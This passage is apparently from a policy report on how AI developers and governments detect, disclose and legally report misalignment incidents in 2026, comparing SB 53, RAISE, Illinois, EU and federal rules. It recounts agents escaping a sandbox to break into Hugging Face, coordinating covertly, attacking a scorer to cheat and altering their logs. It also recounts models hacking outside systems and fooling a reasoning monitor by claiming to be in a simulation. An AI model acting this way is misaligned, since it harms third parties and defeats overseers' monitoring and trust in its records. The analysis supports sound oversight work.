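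OpenAI's monitor watches tasks as they happen. Companies can also search old records, as Anthropic did to find the 2026 cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (logs of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents. According to a later Anthropic assessment, this search missed some of the relevant transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for the evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

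At this scale a company almost has to use AI to check AI, but a model's reasoning can mislead the checker. Anthropic tested whether its current monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Another type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true.

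Anthropic's staff had at first accepted much the same explanation. On 30 July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment, "biased reasoning" (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and "recklessness" (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task). Anthropic now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and says it did so because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

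How a company labels the cause of an incident affects what it does next. Engineers can fix a badly configured network, but if the cause is misalignment, they may also have to change how they train the model. A company that publishes quickly may get the cause wrong, while one that waits leaves everyone else uninformed. Publishing early and correcting the account later, as Anthropic did, is probably better than waiting, provided that people also hear about the correction.

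### Where the findings come out

Companies publish findings about misalignment in several kinds of document.

| Channel | When it appears | What it mainly covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | When a company releases a model | Results of tests on that model | Tests can miss behaviour that appears in real use |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Every three to six months | How dangerous the company's models are, given its safeguards | It covers only a few categories of risk and can be out of date |
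| Incident post | When the company decides to publish | What happened in particular cases | The company chooses the cases, and early explanations may be wrong |
| Research paper | When the research is finished | Why a behaviour occurs and how to reduce it | Researchers often create the situation, so the results may not show how common the behaviour is elsewhere |

System cards are the most regular of these, but they depend on tests that a company thought of in advance. Neither OpenAI's existing tests nor Anthropic's pre-release checks had revealed the behaviour that later caused trouble. Tying publication to release also works poorly when a model is used only inside the company, as OpenAI's was.

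Risk Reports partly fill this gap. Anthropic published the first in February 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report disclosed an internal system called "Model 2" that appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best released model and that the company does not plan to release. Such reports can also reveal failures by the company's staff rather than its models, as the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows.

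In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating. The company raised the rating because it had become less certain. The rating therefore depends on how far a company trusts its arguments, and two careful companies could reach different ratings from the same events.

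These reports go out of date quickly. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, about a month before it came out. Anthropic also removed passages from its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, because they could help people misuse its models or were commercially sensitive. It showed the removed passages both to an internal team whose job is to challenge the report and to technical staff more broadly, and it planned to show them to some outside reviewers.

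In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR examined this part of the report with the help of unpublished material for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion. A reader with only the public text would have found the argument harder to judge.

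### Why one company's count cannot be set beside another's

The channels use different categories, even within one company. Anthropic's August report is organized by the risks named in the company's policy, so hacking has no chapter of its own. Yet a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds that hacking incidents drove more of the report's changes than anything else. These incidents appear under misalignment, monitoring and security, so someone who looked only for a cybersecurity rating would miss them.

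Companies also use different words for similar behaviour. In OpenAI's replay test, the model, for no good reason, logged into its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines. OpenAI judged this low-severity, while Anthropic describes an earlier model's search for users' credentials as "reckless". The two events may have been about equally serious, but the companies have no common scale for comparing them.

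Anthropic's figures for its own incidents depend on the counting method. It reports four incidents, which took place in seven runs. Four of those runs involved the same model attacking the same target, so Anthropic counts them as one incident. The July search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The wider search found four in 481 million, or roughly one in 120 million. The second rate is lower because most of the added transcripts came from situations in which a break-in was much less likely, not because the models had become thousands of times safer.

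OpenAI's account of the GitHub case gives no total. Even a total would be hard to compare with Anthropic's findings, because Anthropic was looking for unauthorised access to outside systems, and a pull request to a public project would probably not qualify. The GitHub post would probably count as a control incident under the US agencies' practices of October 2026, but OpenAI published its account months before those came out.

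Running the same test on different models gives a better comparison. Anthropic rebuilt parts of its incidents as simulations and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of one hacking exercise, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Readers can use these percentages to rank the three models on that exercise, but not to estimate how often any of them would misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic is unsure how concerning the lower figure is. If another company ran the same exercise under the same conditions, outsiders could compare the results.

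Anthropic has announced a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. This would make its record easier to follow over time, but Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to agree on criteria before readers could compare their records.

### Confidential summaries for California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public does not receive these summaries. They are due every three months, unless a company tells the office in writing that it has chosen another reasonable schedule. A company's framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

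The GitHub case is relevant to that risk because the model got out of its sandbox while working inside the company. But the law requires a summary of assessments, not a list of events, so OpenAI could describe its sandbox problems in general terms without mentioning the pull request. An event needs a separate report only if it meets the much narrower legal definition of a critical safety incident.

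An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries. The legislature said secrecy was needed because disclosing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

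The summaries are unlikely to reach many other people. The law exempts them from public records requests and restricts them to officials with a specific need to see them. It expressly allows the state to share incident reports and certain employees' reports with the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. It also requires yearly public statistics on incidents and employee reports, but not on the summaries. The state may therefore learn of a pattern across several companies without anyone else knowing. Even then, the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its conduct, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

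### Reports from staff

Employees may know about an incident that their company has not disclosed to the public or to California. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they report it. It gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk.

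Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

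Suppose a safety engineer at OpenAI had thought the company was restoring access to its long-horizon model too soon. To report this as a catastrophic risk, the engineer would need grounds for believing the model could contribute to harm large enough to meet California's definition of catastrophe. A leaked training trick is far too minor to qualify. It would be easier to argue that the company had broken the law by not following its published framework. But vague promises in a framework make that argument harder, so they weaken protection for staff as well as making the company hard to fine.

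The Institute for Law & AI thinks that California's general employment law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the authorities, even if they aren't a "covered employee" under SB 53 itself. But late amendments removed contractors from the bill, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly protect disclosures to the press or the public, even in an emergency. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large frontier developer, although an employee can also sue for damages.

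Anonymity may not be secure either. If few people know about an incident, the company may be able to work out who reported it, and the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying. An employee may use the internal channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. The Institute points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law.

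The companies' own policies vary. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns to protect AI company staff, notes that the published rules for the anonymous channel cover only violations of that policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public. But outside research partners and evaluators also seem to be able to use the anonymous channel, which would make it broader in this respect than the Californian law.

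Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team. It described this as a conflict of interest because the same team would have to defend the company. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company listed only two ways to report a concern, through its human resources department or directly to a public authority. Another listed six, including reporting to board members and to an independent third party.

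### How much the channels are used

There seem to be no public figures on how often staff at AI companies report concerns or what happens when they do. The campaign post *Call on AI Companies* complained in 2025 that five of the six companies it looked at did not publish their whistleblowing policies. Its interviews with current and former staff suggested that many did not know, understand or trust the internal channels. One interviewee said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. These interviews come from campaigners and cannot show how common such views are. They also predate SB 53, which now requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights. AIWI has since set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six leading companies, which may provide better evidence.

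California has opened an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but Cal OES's page introducing it, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no figures on submissions. The state's yearly statistics begin in January 2027. The Attorney General's statistics will cover only employee reports the office has reviewed, so they will leave out concerns that staff raise only inside a company. A low number would also be hard to interpret, because people may have had little to report or been afraid to report it.

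After Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, Representative Casar asked the company whether anyone inside or outside it had warned it that such an incident could happen. Anthropic replied on 24 August 2026, but Casar's office said in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered this and other questions.

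## Which AI incidents must be reported, and to whom?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report a few kinds of incidents, most of which involve death, injury or serious damage. Companies generally don't have to report other incidents, although US federal agencies now ask them to.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. The state and EU laws require reporting. The federal practices of October 2026 call for some of both, and the public incident databases are a form of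 information sharing.

### California

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
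- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

One injury is enough for the first and third categories, while the second requires a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose a criminal used a model's advice to make a nerve agent and killed 40 people. The developer would probably not have to report this, because nobody stole the weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and 40 deaths are below the threshold. But if a model running warehouse machinery ignored its operator and a conveyor broke a worker's hand, the developer probably would have to report it. Both cases are uncertain because the law does not define loss of control.

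The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, so a company does not have to report a model that disables its monitor during a test for that behaviour. If the model did the same thing during ordinary training, the company might have to report it. Its staff would first have to decide whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't specify how to measure that risk.

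According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the state's reporting form, the developer has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may add to its report later but does not have to.

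Members of the public can use the same portal, and Cal OES (the emergency office) treats their submissions as confidential too. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

California's SB 53 requires every company that trains a model above the law's computing threshold to report incidents, but the fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with billions in investment but few customers could therefore break the reporting rule without facing a fine under SB 53. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines.

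Like the summaries on internal use, incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The emergency office or the Attorney General may pass them to other parts of the state government and to the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The yearly statistics that begin in January 2027 will give only anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. These statistics may contain very little, since few companies train models this large and the definition is narrow.

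SB 53 has no safe harbour, meaning a legal promise that companies will not be penalised for what they report in good faith. A company's lawyers may therefore worry that a report will be used as evidence that the company broke its own safety framework, which the state can also fine it for. This gives the company a reason to interpret the four categories of reportable incident narrowly.

SB 53's employee protections define "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly. Under that definition, the theft of weights also counts if it results only in property damage, and the model does not have to be above the computing threshold. This helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't change what the company must report.

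### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally had its own definition of a safety incident, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition instead, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of how regulators and researchers define, classify and report AI incidents.

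New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, much shorter than California's, but the reports contain the same four items. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, says that the governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the office must set up a channel for developers and the public to report incidents.

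The penalties may also be higher. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, though it did so before the governor signed the final text. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, and IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, notes that private citizens cannot sue under it.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which repeats California's four incident categories almost word for word. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, the same deadline as New York's. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Incident reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the first yearly report with anonymised information is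 due by January 2029. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in January 2028.

Illinois defines the start of its reporting period more precisely than California does. California's period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, while Illinois's starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Suppose a monitoring system stops sending data on a Monday, and on Wednesday engineers find log entries suggesting that the model switched it off. They spend three more weeks confirming this and deciding how much it adds to the risk of catastrophe. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period could start on that Wednesday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended.

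Once all three laws are in force, a developer with a serious incident will have to send reports to four state offices. This duplication seems to add little work, since a report containing the same four pieces of information and filed within 72 hours would probably satisfy all three states. The more serious problem is that the three laws leave out mostly the same events, including some near misses, because New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident.

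### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is broader than California's in some ways. It has no minimum number of victims, so the nerve agent attack would very likely count. It also covers violations of rights. If an AI recruitment tool illegally rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, this could be a serious incident in the EU but would not be a critical safety incident in California.

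For companies that follow the Code of Practice, Kodama and Chen list these deadlines for reporting to the EU's AI Office:

- 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights out of the company;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Code also requires more information than the American states do. While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The reports must include the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns the company has noticed since releasing the model, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. The company must keep its records for at least five years and tell its users and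 the businesses that build on its models how to report incidents.

Staged reports like these suit AI incidents because the first explanation is often wrong, as when Anthropic revised its account of its models' break-ins. A California official who received only an initial report might never learn of the revision.

The Act's definition depends on actual harm. If an agent escaped from its sandbox and an engineer stopped it before it did any, that would not normally count as a serious incident. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches is an exception, since a company must report a serious breach even if nobody has yet used the stolen model to hurt anyone.

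### The federal practices

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 cover five stages of handling an incident: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

The agencies' term "control incident" is much broader than any of the state categories. It requires no injury, and it covers breaches of "implicit" policies as well as written ones. It also extends beyond computer security, and the agencies' examples include agents that operate physical machinery without authorisation, contact outsiders or make unauthorised payments. If an agent told to organise a staff meeting paid for a conference room without permission, this could be a control incident even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

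However, the action must be "significant", and the agencies list a common severity scale as future work. In the meantime, they ask companies to create their own scoring systems, so one company might score the conference room case as a control incident while another dismisses it as a nuisance.

An event counts as a near miss only if it presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. It would probably count if an agent found a working administrator password but stopped before using it. The agencies want companies to share such cases because they can reveal weak controls before damage occurs.

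The exclusion for actions directed by an attacker covers prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. If an agent followed hidden instructions on a page and emailed its user's files to a stranger, the agencies would regard the action as instructed. They treat agents with deliberately planted backdoors the same way.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. It also complains that the practices address the organisations that train and test agents and neglect those whose systems the agents break into. Mitiga has a commercial interest in advising the victims, but the criticism of the definition has some merit. A company cannot classify an event until it knows why the agent acted, which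 may take weeks to investigate, and a victim whose files have disappeared needs help whatever the reason.

The exclusion also makes sense because an agent that obeys a criminal and an agent that ignores its own operator need different fixes, and mixing the two would make it harder to tell whether misalignment is becoming more common. The excluded cases can still be cybersecurity incidents, which have their own reporting rules. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Together, the two parts would cover both attacks on agents and agents' own failures.

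The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises whom the agencies want companies to tell. Companies should first notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if those systems were only a step on the way to its final target, and give their response teams timelines and transcripts. They should then make any reports that existing laws require, including cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement. After that, the agencies ask for voluntary reports to two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as any damage to computer systems.

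The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the last practice as a request to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The request is so flexible that a company can easily satisfy it while saying very little.

Other practices could make the reports more reliable. The agencies ask companies to keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, including actions that its controls rejected. Humans should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the agent's should cross-check them. These checks could have improved Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins.

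A National Law Review article expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company has behaved reasonably, and their definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. The practices could then be cited in court against a company that ignored them. But the article also advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations, because the agencies do not address legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers confidential. Companies that take this advice may share less of what they learn than the agencies hope.

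### Could one federal report replace the state reports?

California's emergency office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rule if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois goes further and requires its emergency agency to designate federal rules that qualify.

The October practices would be a poor substitute because reporting under them is voluntary and has no binding deadline. They could become compulsory, however, if California accepted them. A developer that chooses to comply through a designated federal document breaks state law if it fails to meet that document's standards, even if the document is only guidance.

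The White House's Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael to design a federal reporting channel, which would be a more natural replacement. To qualify in California, it would need to cover at least roughly the same events as SB 53, with a comparable deadline. If it also covered control incidents and near misses, companies could send fewer reports while the government learned more. A narrow voluntary channel would give companies another place to report without replacing any existing ones.

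### The OECD framework and the public databases

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to give governments a common form for reporting AI incidents. Its February 2025 framework contains 29 criteria and is meant as a global benchmark, but it creates no duty to report. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms resemble those in the EU's definition but also include harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights.

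The OECD form includes questions about the setting in which people used the system, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted, and which groups the incident affected, such as children, trade unions or businesses. It separates direct causes from contributing factors and lists more specific explanations, such as human error, intentional misuse and excessive reliance on the system.

Three public collections define AI incidents differently, so they include different events. The AI Incident Database accepts events in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media for events that fit the OECD's definition. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository includes events that could cause harm, but only once they are public.

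These databases are open to everyone, which makes them more useful to researchers than confidential government files. Their main weakness is coverage, since an escape inside a company's test environment will not appear in any of them unless the company or an employee tells someone. The AI Incident Database's totals also depend partly on how active its volunteers are, and it publishes a leaderboard of contributors to encourage submissions. A rise in recorded incidents could come from worse AI systems, more AI systems, or more people looking for incidents.

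Outside reports still matter because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms are also too diffuse for a developer to see in its own logs. If a chatbot gave slightly wrong medical advice to thousands of people, doctors might notice the pattern before the company did.

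### The rules side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Do near misses count? | Do training and testing count? | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Emergency office; in urgent cases, any suitable authority | Only certain deception of the developer | Yes, except deception in tests designed to elicit it | Yearly anonymised information from 2027 |
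| New York RAISE Act | California's definition | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California | Nothing yet; the law starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's definition | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Emergency agency and Attorney General; in urgent cases, any suitable authority | As in California | As in California | Yearly anonymised information by 2029 |
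| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | Generally no | The Act's definition depends on the harm, not the stage | No duty to publish individual reports |
| US federal practices | Control incidents | None that binds | Affected parties; NIST and NSA centres; others where the law requires | Yes | Yes, this is their main subject | Details the company thinks appropriate, as early as feasible |
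| OECD framework | Harm from developing, using or malfunctioning AI | None | None of its own | No | Yes, if harm results | Depends on who uses the framework |
| Public databases | Alleged harm; some include potential harm | None | Database editors | In some | If the event becomes known | The entries themselves |

No regime in the table is the strictest for every kind of event. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody has been hurt. A company that follows the EU Code must tell the AI Office within five days. California, New York and Illinois require it to report the theft only after a death or injury. By then the thieves may have had the model for months, and a state that knew earlier could have warned hospitals or power companies.

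If the model copied its own weights out of the company, this would also be a control incident, so the federal agencies would ask for a voluntary report. The three states would require a report if the model had deceived its developer to escape and this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escaped through an existing security gap, without deceiving anyone, might not meet that test. Under the state laws, the duty to report therefore depends on how the model escaped, even though the company has lost control of the same weights in both cases.

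Near misses have the weakest coverage. Older high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Some researchers want mandatory reports of all incidents and near misses, partly because small harms can add up to a serious problem. But companies would then have to write, and officials would have to read, many trivial reports. The burden would be substantial for AI agents, which can make thousands of attempts at a task in a day. A common severity scale would let governments require reports of dangerous near misses without requiring one for every blocked command.

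### Combining the records

Even if companies reported every incident, researchers would still have trouble combining the reports because definitions and taxonomies differ. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between these two problems. Definitions determine who has a legal duty to report, and governments will eventually have to reconcile the conflicts between them. Taxonomies sort incidents into categories, and several can usefully coexist because they answer different questions.

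Suppose an AI agent that orders stock for a chain of pharmacies confuses two drugs with similar names. A pharmacist approves the order without reading it. The pharmacies give 200 customers the wrong tablets, and three of them go to hospital.

A database that uses the MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy would classify an incident by who or what caused it, whether it was intentional, and when it happened, so an entry might read "AI, unintentional, after deployment". A database that uses CSET's harm framework might record the same incident as tangible harm to physical health. Both entries would be correct, but a researcher who combined the databases could not count the unintentional AI errors that harmed people's health, because neither database records both the cause and the harm.

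Two people using the same taxonomy could also disagree about the cause, with one naming the AI system and the other the pharmacist. The number of incidents is unclear too, since there was one bad order, 200 customers with the wrong tablets and three people in hospital. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open question when an incident begins and ends, and whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. The European Commission's reporting template includes a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define it, so a company could enter the day it fixed the software or the day the last patient recovered.

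These differences make comparison harder, but researchers have still used public databases to study recurring harms and how organisations respond to them. Sidhu and colleagues compared documents and did not measure how often people classify real incidents differently, so their paper cannot show how much the differences distort such research. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry, which limits what researchers can do even with a single database.

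Sidhu and colleagues propose a shared reporting template. Researchers can also reclassify incidents in public databases by reading the original descriptions, which would solve most of the pharmacy problem. They will not be able to do this for incidents that companies report to California or Illinois, because they will see only anonymised summaries rather than descriptions of what happened in each incident.

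## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the reporting rules?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside computer systems or contacted outsiders without being told to. No American law clearly required the companies to report any of these incidents, and it is still unsettled which incidents the EU's rules cover. The public mostly learned about them because a company, a victim or an outside researcher chose to publish.

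### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in a sandbox with no direct internet access.

The trouble began in training runs two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been working separately started leaving each other messages on 12 May, in an internal system for installing software. On 26 May they also reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not know about the messages or grasp their importance.

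A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and to the message board, and those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the system. OpenAI repaired it, which also wiped the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

A day later the agents had a new message board and internet access again. From 11 to 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and announced the attack on 16 July.

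OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI began an internal investigation after another alert, this time about its own systems. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face and concluded that its own agents were probably the attackers. It made this public on 21 July.

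The victim was therefore the first to notice and disclose the break-in. OpenAI made the connection 7 days after the break-in ended, 23 days after the June alert and 55 days after its agents first reached the internet. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The announcement left out what staff had seen in May and June, which OpenAI disclosed only in August.

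A spokesperson said OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes a European Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before going public. OpenAI published only about a day after making the connection, so it must have told the Commission almost immediately.

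### What the August reports established

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published their own analysis of the agents' behaviour, which OpenAI had asked them to study. Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to a METR text reposted by beSpacific (2026). They took no payment.

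*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings from about 1,300 agent transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents attacked to find the test's solutions. The agents had worked out a way to produce the answers within four hours of finding each other. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their cheating. The scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so, as OpenAI later explained, the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions.

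OpenAI's report is more useful on the causes inside the company. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but was not running them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

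The two reports provide only OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew in May and June, and of whether they should have stopped the test. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, so they could not study the training runs in May, where the behaviour began, or the agents' continued attacks on OpenAI's systems until 19 July. They had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have".

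OpenAI also made a smaller omission by not publishing the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how far the wording of the task encouraged the attack. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months.

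### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the break-in happened, and OpenAI is a large Californian developer. But Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency services office testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

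Nobody had died or been injured, so only the law's category for models that deceive their developer could have applied. The law's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests hacking. KQED, however, says the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

The agents' attempts to alter their logs could therefore support an argument that OpenAI should have reported the incident, though not a strong one. METR and Redwood rarely saw signs that agents meant to deceive people rather than the scorer, and to require a report, the deception would also have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's answer was probably right, but he gave it 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs.

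Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require companies to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not some of the other incidents of 2026, such as a false tip to the police, because they involved no confidential information.

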